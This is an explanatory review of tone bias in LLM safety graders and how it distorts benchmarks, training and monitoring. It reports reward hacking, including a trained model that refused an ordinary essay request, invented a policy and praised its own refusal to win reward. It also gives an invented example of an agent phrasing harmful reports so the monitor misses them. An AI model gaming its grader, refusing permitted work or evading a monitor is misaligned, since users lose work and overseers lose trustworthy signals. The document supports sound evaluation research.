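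The juries agreed with human annotators on 70% to 71% of pairs, while single graders ranged from 62% to 71%. The jury of small models gained the most over its individual members. It scored 70%, while its best member scored 69% and the others between 62% and 66%.

The Strong jury was the least sensitive to misleading features, but it still reacted to apologies and to the order of the replies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant show this in charts without giving numbers. The jury may have still reacted to apologies because they moved all three members' win rates in the same direction, by 1, 4 and 6 points. Changing the order of the replies moved Claude 3 Sonnet's win rates by 16 points in one direction and Llama 3 70B's by 18 in the other, so these errors partly offset each other. Of the 11 graders, only Command R clearly marked apologies down.

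The members' results can also be used to estimate roughly how the jury would judge a reply against a copy that apologizes. Command R Plus nearly always declared a tie, so the jury would choose the apologizing copy only when both other members did. Their net win rates for that copy were 46 and 66. If neither member ever chose the original, the jury would choose the apologizing copy in 12% to 46% of comparisons, or about 30% if the two members' errors were independent. That is far below GPT-4 Turbo's 97%, but still a clear bias.

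Other evidence favors mixing models rather than prompts. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that the choice of model causes more disagreement between graders than the prompt or the rating scale. Its panels of three different models also did better than panels that could include the same model twice.

However, different models can make similar errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. A panel may also do no better than its best member. *aipsy-judge* (2026) describes a study of safety grading for users with psychosis in which the best single grader scored 0.75 on kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, and the panel scored 0.74.

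Using one stable grader can be cheaper than using a panel. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the token refusal flipped less than 1% of the verdicts of Qwen-Plus and of Claude Haiku 4.5. A majority vote among these two and GPT-4o-mini would flip only if Qwen-Plus or Claude did, so it would flip on at most about 1% of the replies that all three had caught. But Claude alone does at least as well with a third of the calls. A panel makes more sense when a developer doesn't know which additions will mislead which grader.

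### Step-by-step reasoning, rubrics and order swaps

Soumik implemented nine grading strategies, including a plain baseline, on five graders. He measured agreement with human preferences on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions, and accuracy on about 200 pairs from LLMBar, where the worse answer has superficial appeal. The "combined" strategy uses a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, runs each comparison in both orders, and declares a tie if the two verdicts conflict. The table gives the percentage of correct choices:

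| Grader | MT-Bench: plain | MT-Bench: step by step | MT-Bench: combined | LLMBar: plain | LLMBar: step by step | LLMBar: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

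The combined strategy helped three graders on MT-Bench but hurt three on LLMBar. Much of the harm probably comes from the rule about ties, because one answer in each LLMBar pair is clearly better and so every tie counts as an error. Swapping the order of the answers alone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on LLMBar from 73.4% to 62.3%. A rubric with five scored criteria, used alone, changed agreement on MT-Bench by at most about 2 points.

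Step-by-step reasoning was the safest choice because it never lowered accuracy in either test. It also weakened the graders' preference for Markdown formatting. On a scale where 0 means no preference, the score fell from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Step-by-step reasoning takes one call, though a longer one, while the combined strategy takes two and cost about $0.001 per comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4.

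Claude Sonnet 4's results also show that better agreement with people doesn't mean less bias. The combined strategy raised its agreement on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, but its preference for Markdown rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. A developer who checked only agreement would have missed this increase. Soumik did not test politeness or safety verdicts, so it is unknown whether step-by-step reasoning would reduce the effect of an apology.

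### Training graders on misleading examples

The Zhou team that compared 18 graders on rewritten replies (not the team that tested the two rubrics) also trained graders to resist misleading features, such as a confident tone or flattery. They had GPT-4o write extra wrong answers that contained subtle errors and displayed one of these features, then trained the graders to prefer the original good answer.

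The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, both as a grader that writes out its verdict and as a reward model. The flip rate is an average over the types of bias that apply to each kind of grader. JudgeBench and RM-Bench are general tests of grading quality. All figures are percentages:

| Training | Flip rate | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on altered pairs | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
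| Written verdict: none | 26.9 | 71.8 | 61.4 | 37.1 | 45.8 |
| Written verdict: ordinary examples | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 | 53.4 | 61.8 |
| Written verdict: misleading examples added | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| Reward model: ordinary examples | 33.3 | 77.0 | 56.9 | 60.9 | 69.8 |
| Reward model: misleading examples added | 12.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 58.3 | 71.3 |

Training on ordinary examples alone lowered the flip rate from 26.9% to 20.7%, so 20.7% is the fair baseline for judging the misleading examples. Adding those examples roughly halved the rate to 10.8%, but it also lowered scores on the two general tests by 2 to 4 points. The reward model's flip rate fell by almost two-thirds, with mixed effects on the general tests. The best mix for the written-verdict grader was one misleading example for every four ordinary ones. Equal numbers gave a similar flip rate but worse results on all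 four of the study's general tests.

The accuracy figures suggest that the training overcorrected. Before it, graders did worse on the altered pairs than on the originals, as expected if the misleading features fooled them. Afterward, they did better on the altered pairs, by about 5 points in both cases. A grader that ignored the features should do about equally well on both. The likely explanation is that the feature usually appeared in the worse answer in the training examples, as in most of the test pairs, so the graders learned to treat it as a sign of a bad answer. A flip rate can't show this because it counts only new errors.

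For a safety grader, the equivalent mistake would be to treat politeness as a sign that a reply is unsafe. Training on polite and blunt versions of both safe and unsafe replies could prevent this.

Training may also fail to transfer to features that the examples didn't cover. The critic that Yin and colleagues tested was trained on four types of bias. On three new types, the critic lowered accuracy in five of nine tests.

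Another approach corrects the grader's scores afterward without changing the grader itself. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) compares the grader's confidence with human preferences within many groups of cases, such as pairs in which one answer is much longer, and adjusts the confidence where it is systematically too high or too low. The method improved accuracy on general preference benchmarks, but it needs human-labeled cases.

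A grader's confidence can be accurate within each group even if the grader relies on tone. In the earlier invented example of 100 labeled replies, 40 of the 45 with apologies were safe, and 10 of the 55 without apologies were safe. A grader could give every reply with an apology an 89% chance of being safe and every other reply an 18% chance. Its confidence would match the share of replies that humans labeled safe in each group, even though it considered only the apology. The correction would reveal this error only if the labeled cases included enough harmful replies with apologies.

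### Why the grader's explanation is a weak check

Many graders explain their verdicts, and a developer might try to catch tone bias by reading the explanations. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether explanations are reliable enough for this. They gave five small open-weight models pairs of summaries with the same content in different words. They labeled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by an older program, swapped the labels, or used a meaningless badge. The summaries didn't change, so any consistent change in the grader's output came from the labels.

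Explanations sometimes changed to fit the label even when the verdict stayed the same. This happened in about 43% of unchanged verdicts for Mistral 7B and 25% to 35% for Llama 3.1 8B, but in no more than about 10% for the other three models. These explanations included reasons that could not have decided the verdict, because the grader reached the same verdict without the label.

Tapwal and colleagues also made one summary sound more confident without changing its facts, and compared three grading procedures:

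| Procedure | Shift of verdicts toward the confident summary (points) | Explanations that fit the confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with a short explanation | 4–11 | 48–67% |
| Verdict based on four criteria | 8–14 | 50–70% |
| Evidence first, then scores, then verdict | 0–2 | 18–26% |

Judging by four criteria (accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency) made the bias worse. A confident text may well seem more fluent, so the grader can justify preferring it by citing the rubric, and a person reading the explanation would see nothing wrong.

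In the evidence-first procedure, the grader must quote passages for each criterion before stating a preference, then score the summaries using only those quotations. This takes several calls and leads to more ties. It looks promising for safety grading, where a grader could first quote any harmful instructions and then judge them without the polite text around them. But Tapwal and colleagues tested it only on summaries, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they give no margins of error.

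A stronger model's critique of its own verdict can be misleading too. Claude Opus 4.6 made 106 errors on Yin and colleagues' pairs with fabricated citations. An advance warning corrected 62 of them, but self-critique corrected only 28. In its critiques, the model typically recognized that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased.

Reading a grader's explanations can reveal a bad reason, such as calling a reply safe because it begins with a refusal. But a sensible explanation doesn't show that tone had no effect. A developer has to change the tone and grade the text again to find out whether it did.

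### How to audit a grader for tone bias

Zhou and colleagues, in the study of safety verdicts, recommend that evaluators add their test sentences to the replies they are about to score and report the flip rate beside the result. A fuller audit has six steps:

1. **Sample the material.** Take harmful and safe replies from the source that the grader will score, and have people label them. Include borderline cases and harmful prose such as disinformation, where flips were most common. For agents, sample whole transcripts.
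2. **Change the tone in both directions.** Make harmful replies sound courteous or cautious, and safe ones sound blunt or alarming. If the change is a fixed added sentence, a program can confirm that the original text is intact. Whole rewrites sound more natural but need a second rewrite to cancel side effects. Test added claims separately from tone, and include a neutral sentence of similar length as a control. In an agent transcript, change only the agent's prose and leave the tool calls and results alone.
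3. **Measure the noise floor.** Grade every original three times. Do the same for the altered versions that show the largest effects.
4. **Count the changes in each direction.** Record how many verdicts moved toward "safe" and how many toward "unsafe", including corrections of earlier mistakes. This shows whether the grader became more lenient, stricter or merely erratic.
5. **Have people check the content.** Mix texts whose verdicts flipped with others whose verdicts didn't. Ask at least two people who don't know the hypothesis, or which verdicts changed, whether the content is the same and whether the reply is harmful.
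6. **Report the result beside the safety score.** An invented example would be: "The grader called 12% of replies unsafe. Courteous additions flipped 2% of its correct 'unsafe' verdicts, and blunt additions flipped 1% of its correct 'safe' verdicts. The noise floor was 0.5%."

For step 4, Zhou and colleagues use McNemar's exact test, which ignores verdicts that stayed the same. If the added text has no consistent direction, each change is equally likely to go either way. The probability that six changes all go the same way is then 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%, which is below the usual 5% threshold. For five changes, it is 6.3%. An auditor who tries nine additions has to correct for multiple tests. With the strictest common correction, an addition that changes verdicts in only one direction has to change at least nine verdicts to be significant.

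An audit of agent transcripts can also test two remedies from earlier sections: removing the agent's prose and letting the grader inspect the environment state.

### How many cases an audit needs

Finding no flips doesn't show that the flip rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no flips in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

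(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

For 300 cases, *p* is 0.99%, so a grader with no flips in those cases could still have a true flip rate of about 1%. An auditor would need about 3,000 cases to lower this limit to 0.1%.

Small audits can easily miss a 2% effect, which is what Zhou and colleagues found for tone-only additions on their most vulnerable grader. If the true flip rate is 2%, an audit of 50 cases has a 36% chance of finding no flips, an audit of 100 cases has a 13% chance, and an audit of 300 cases has about a 0.2% chance.

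An observed rate also has a margin of error. Six flips in 300 cases is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9% to 4.3%, according to the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions.

Only verdicts that were originally correct count toward the 300, so if a grader catches 80% of harmful replies, the auditor needs 375 harmful replies. Grading the same 300 replies with nine different additions doesn't provide 2,700 independent cases, because the verdict on a borderline reply may flip under several additions.

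An audit of 300 harmful and 300 safe single replies needs 4,200 verdicts if the grader judges each reply three times in its original form and once with each of four additions. At the prices Zhou and colleagues paid, that would cost less than $2, not counting the human check. Agent transcripts are much longer and would cost more.

The audit's result applies only to the model, rubric and kinds of wording it tested. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate for the token refusal differed more than tenfold between two rubrics, so a developer who changes the rubric needs to repeat the audit.

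## Effects on safety benchmarks, training and monitoring

Developers use graders' verdicts to decide which model to release, which replies to reinforce in training and which transcripts a person should read. A tone bias can be harmless in one of these uses but cause serious problems in another.

### Two equally unsafe models with different scores

In an invented example, two models each give an unsafe reply to 10% of a benchmark's requests. Model A opens 80% of its unsafe replies with a token refusal, and model B never does. The grader is perfect except that it misses 19.9% of the unsafe replies that open this way, the rate at which the token refusal flipped GPT-4o-mini's verdicts under the long rubric. The benchmark then reports

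10% × (1 − 0.80 × 0.199) = 8.4%

for model A and 10% for model B. Model A would look safer than B even if its true rate were 11.8%.

A larger benchmark makes this problem worse. With 1,000 requests per model, chance often produces a gap of 1.6 points, so a careful reader would ignore it. With about 2,600 requests per model, the same gap is statistically significant, even though the models are equally unsafe.

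The token refusal is an added claim, and most graders resist it. The flip rate for tone-only additions on GPT-4o-mini was 2.1%. If the grader instead missed that share of those replies, the benchmark would report 9.8% for model A. An error that small matters only when two models are nearly tied. Readers may still take a small gap between models seriously, because few papers report uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

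### When a grader's errors cancel

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a general formula for this kind of error. They study attack success rates, the share of harmful requests on which an attempt to trick a model works. If a share α of a model's replies is truly unsafe, a grader will on average report

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe replies that the grader flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe replies that it flags. In the invented example, the FPR is 0 for both models, but the TPR is 84% for model A and 100% for model B.

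If a grader has the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) on both models, the reported gap between their rates of unsafe replies equals the true gap multiplied by (TPR − FPR). The ranking is correct on average, provided the grader flags unsafe replies at a higher rate than safe ones. This is the best argument for using an imperfect grader, because a developer can score a model before and after safety training and learn whether it improved, even if both scores are wrong.

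The argument fails if training also changes how the model words its replies, as it easily can. Li and colleagues found that apologies nearly disappeared from OpenAI's and Anthropic's refusals within two years. A grader that treats apologies as a sign of safety could have reported a decline in safety over that period even if the models had refused the same requests.

A grader can be equally accurate on two systems and still report different unsafe rates when the true rates are the same. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each give unsafe replies half the time and a grader that is right on 80% of the replies from each. The grader flags 46% of the first system's replies as unsafe and 60% of the second's. Those figures imply that it flags 76% of unsafe and 16% of safe replies from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second.

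Graders can be less accurate on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of replying safely. A rule-based grader and one based on GPT-4 both often labeled these replies harmful, an error they rarely made on other models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a grader's accuracy separately for each model tested, but few studies do.

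### Four models whose replies were all harmful

Zhou and colleagues checked whether their eight graders agreed on which of four models was safest. Before the researchers added any text, all eight gave the same verdict on only 55.5% of the 600 replies. The crude keyword rule accounts for some of the disagreement, since Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini agreed with each other on 94.2%. To see how far each ranking depended on the particular replies, the researchers redrew the sample at random 2,000 times:

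| Grader | Model ranked safest | Share of redrawn samples with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Llama-2-7B | 98% |
| Keyword rule | Vicuna-13B | 93% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama-2-7B | 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini, long rubric | Vicuna-13B | 70% |
| Qwen-Plus | Llama-2-7B | 70% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama-2-7B | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini, short rubric | GPT-4 | 53% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39% |

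This result is weaker evidence against safety rankings than it looks, because the test was unusually hard. Judging by the published counts, the rankings cover only replies that the benchmark labels harmful, 75 from each model, so by those labels all four models tie at 100% unsafe. A grader therefore ranks as safest the model whose harmful replies it missed most often. GPT-4o-mini, for example, ranked Vicuna safest because it missed more of Vicuna's replies than of any other model's. Rankings would be steadier for models that really differed in safety.

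Zhou and colleagues' counts also show that adding the same text to every model's replies can distort a comparison between models. GPT-4o-mini originally labeled as unsafe 93% of Vicuna's harmful replies and 99% of GPT-4's. With the token refusal in front of every reply, the figures fell to about 57% and 91%, widening the gap to more than 30 points. Vicuna would have appeared much safer, although its replies were as harmful as before.

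A scoring rule based on style can also change a study's conclusions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models in several software setups and scored 60,112 results. Detecting refusals with a keyword rule instead of a language-model grader would have created, reversed or overstated four of five findings. Tone is far from the largest influence on a score. Presenting the same questions as multiple choice instead of open-ended changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points.

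### Graders on the output of attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests graders on replies that models gave under attack. The researchers put 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models, both directly and with four attack methods. People rated the harmfulness of 6,642 of the replies on a five-point scale, and the researchers compared these ratings with the verdicts of four published graders, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier.

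On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing scores 50%, the graders did little better than chance. With plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Another grader, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 on the Llama replies, depending on the attack, so a different threshold would not have helped much.

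The result covers only replies that a fifth LLM grader had already flagged as harmful, because people labeled no others. They judged 5,205 of these replies, or 78%, harmless. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) The sample therefore contains many cases that mislead graders and leaves out the plain refusals that graders handle easily. It also leaves out every harmful reply that the fifth LLM grader missed, and token refusals cause graders to miss harmful replies.

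The study did not vary tone, but it shows that a grader's error rate depends on which model wrote the reply and which attack produced it. Errors therefore won't reliably cancel in comparisons between models or attacks. Combining the graders did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them gave the wrong verdict.

### Many attempts multiply false alarms

Researchers often count an attack as successful if any one of many attempts works. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one method succeeded on 89% of requests and its rival on 31%. The winning method had 392 attempts at each request, while the rival had one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is

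1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%.

The same arithmetic applies to a grader's errors. Suppose a model never gives an unsafe reply, but the grader wrongly flags 1% of its safe ones, independently each time. With 392 attempts per request, the grader would report a successful attack on 98% of requests.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found signs of this with best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts per request. In the paper's main example, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people had judged harmful.

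### Choosing the reply with the highest score

A developer can generate several replies and keep the one a grader scores highest, or train a model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Both methods favor anything that raises the score, including qualities the grader rewards by mistake.

Suppose that a score is the sum of a reply's true quality and a tone bonus. Both vary independently from reply to reply along bell curves, with standard deviations σ_q for quality and σ_b for the bonus. If a developer keeps the best-scoring of *n* replies, that reply's tone bonus will on average exceed the ordinary one by

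*m* × σ_b² / √(σ_q² + σ_b²),

where *m* depends only on *n* and is about 1.77 for 16 replies. The gain in true quality follows the same formula with σ_q² on top. The table gives both gains for 16 replies and a tone bonus with a standard deviation of 3 points:

| Standard deviation of true quality | Gain in true quality | Gain in tone bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 16.9 | 1.5 |
| 3 points | 3.7 | 3.7 |
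| 1 point | 0.6 | 5.0 |

A grader's bias toward polite, helpful-sounding replies does little harm when the replies differ widely in quality, because the selected reply is still much better than average, but it decides which reply is selected when they are about equally good. Training tends to shrink differences in quality as the model masters the task, so a bias that hardly matters at first can later become the main influence on selection.

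### Training with a bonus for polite closings

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of tone in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Reward hacking means a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on health questions. One grader scored each answer against a rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer ended politely or reassuringly. Other runs gave the bonus for particular words or self-praise.

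| Training | Score on HealthBench, a test of health answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| Rubric score only | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for polite closings | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

Ordinary training raised the score by 4.6 points, and the bonus for politeness canceled 4.2 of them. The model began to exploit that bonus around step 68, earlier than in any other run, but did not begin to exploit the bonus for self-praise until about step 460. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how often each habit appeared in good and bad answers early in training. Polite closings were about equally common in both, so ordinary training did not discourage them, while self-praise was more common in bad answers.

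The effect also depended on the task. On an instruction-following dataset, the model never learned to exploit the bonus for politeness, perhaps because it rarely wrote polite closings there and so was rarely rewarded for them.

Wang and colleagues deliberately gave their grader a large, consistent tone bias. Real graders may have nothing like it, since Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that a friendly closing offer hardly affected safety verdicts. Wang's experiment therefore shows that a model can quickly learn to exploit a tone bias during training, but not that ordinary graders reward politeness. It also measured the quality of health advice, and none of the training experiments described here directly tests how tone affects safety verdicts.

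### What models learned from unmodified graders

Other experiments used graders with no planted bias. The clearest case is school mathematics, where researchers can check the answers. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small Qwen model was shown the correct answers and graded another model's solutions. The scores it gave rose sharply during training, but the share of correct solutions peaked early.

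Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar pattern in open-ended answers. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same test answers every 20 steps. The score GPT-4o-mini gave rose to 72%, while the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. On science questions, the score Claude gave fell by about 22 points from its peak.

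Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed difference in the two graders' standards can't explain why one score falls while the other rises, because it would only shift one curve by a constant amount. As a remedy, they left out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no single criterion was always worth exploiting. Dropping about half the criteria raised Claude's average late score by 7 points on science and 2 on medicine, although the scores still declined from their peaks.

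Developers train with weaker graders because they are cheaper. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which is too expensive for grading every reply. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the token refusal misled GPT-4o-mini more often than any other model, though nobody checked whether that weakness played a part here.

In one experiment, a model learned to exploit its grader by producing what looked like responsible refusals. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small graders to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, and then used them to train other models. When the graders scored without reasoning first, the trained models reached nearly the maximum reward, but gpt-oss-120b's scores for them fell.

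With graders that reasoned first, gpt-oss-120b's scores also rose, but not because the replies were good. Asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, a trained Llama 3.1 8B refused, invented a policy against writing essays, and added a note praising its own reply: "This response correctly refused the task, gave a clear reason, and offered alternatives." The researchers found the same strategy in all 100 replies they inspected. This model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, placing it above Gemini 2.5.

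The trick combines an unnecessary refusal, false claims and a fake end-of-reply marker, so it doesn't show the effect of tone alone. Two other models the researchers trained did much worse on Arena-Hard. Still, gpt-oss-120b kept giving the replies high scores after the researchers added rules against the trick to its instructions.

Models can also pick up a tone without such elaborate deception. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that training led the smallest Qwen model to open nearly every reply with "Unfortunately", usually followed by a phrase such as "I must inform you". Many of these replies were truthful, which suggests the opening earned reward whatever came after it. The study did not test the opening's effect separately.

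Better graders don't remove the problem if the rubric is incomplete. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 preferred a trained model to the original on 85.8% of medical prompts when the panel used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%.

### Which flaw a model finds first

A model can exploit a grader's flaw only if it produces the text that triggers it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied how often a model produced each worthless answer, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:", by how often the grader accepted it. The model exploited such a flaw in 12 of the 36 main training runs on mathematics. The first flaw it exploited had the highest product in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

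If this also held for safety grading, a weak bias toward a common habit could matter more than a strong bias toward a rare one. Suppose half of a model's harmful replies include a cautious sentence, and this makes the grader pass 2% of them. Then 1% of all harmful replies receive an undeserved reward. If one harmful reply in 1,000 opens with a token refusal, and the grader passes 20% of those, only 0.02% of all harmful replies are rewarded this way. Tests that measure only flip rates would wrongly rank the token refusal as the greater risk.

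The same study gives some reason for optimism, because models almost never produced the worthless answers naturally. Lyu and colleagues had to teach models to give these answers first, and untaught models did not exploit any flaw within 300 steps. One grader, xVerify, accepted each worthless answer on at most 0.4% of problems, and no model exploited it. But a grader's ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict how well it resisted exploitation. On hard problems, models exploited the more accurate of two related graders in all three runs, but the less accurate one in only one run.

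### Transcripts that nobody reads

In monitoring, a grader screens transcripts and people read the ones it flags. If the grader, or a faster classifier that runs before it, such as OpenAI's, misses a harmful transcript, people may never see the transcript and notice the mistake.

In an invented example, a company screens 100,000 agent transcripts, of which 100 are harmful. Its grader catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so reviewers get 1,089 transcripts. Then the agent starts opening 80% of its harmful reports with a sentence that makes the grader miss 19.9% of the affected reports it would otherwise have caught. The grader now catches 76 harmful transcripts instead of 90, and reviewers get 1,075 transcripts in total. They would hardly notice such a small drop in their workload, and they couldn't tell from the transcripts they read what was missing.

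Spot checks don't help much either. The 24 missed transcripts are among about 98,900 that the grader passed, so a random sample of 1,000 has only a 22% chance of including one or more of them. The company would need to read about 12,000 to have a 95% chance. It could measure misses with much less work by planting known harmful transcripts with varied wording, but this would cover only the kinds of harm someone thought to plant.

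Changes in tone are also hard to see in individual transcripts. Wang and colleagues had language models look for signs of reward hacking in the logs of six training runs. A monitor that judged samples from one training step at a time missed reward hacking in three runs, including the one with polite closings. Agents that could compare early and late replies detected it in all six, and they dated its start in the politeness run to within 33 steps. A sudden rise in polite closings suggests that something has gone wrong, but it isn't visible in a single reply. All six runs contained reward hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agents would raise a false alarm.

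### Checking graders against people

Validating a grader against a small sample of human labels can be badly misleading. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a grading prompt that developers adjusted until it matched human labels on 80% of the 15 software projects they were using to test it. On the full set of 54, it matched only 51.9%. If the 15 were part of the 54 and each project had one label, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

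Human labels contain errors too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked 90 labels from hired annotators and agreed with 95% of them. In Zhou and colleagues' check, people disagreed with the benchmark's own labels on 12 of 145 items, or 8%.

Even a small human error rate matters when unsafe replies are rare. Under Chouldechova and colleagues' formula, reviewers who mislabel 5% of both safe and unsafe replies would report that a model is unsafe 5.9% of the time when the true rate is 1%. Replacing an LLM grader with people therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate score. Human review still helps when comparing two models if reviewers make mistakes equally often on both, because an LLM grader that is swayed by token refusals favors whichever model uses them more.
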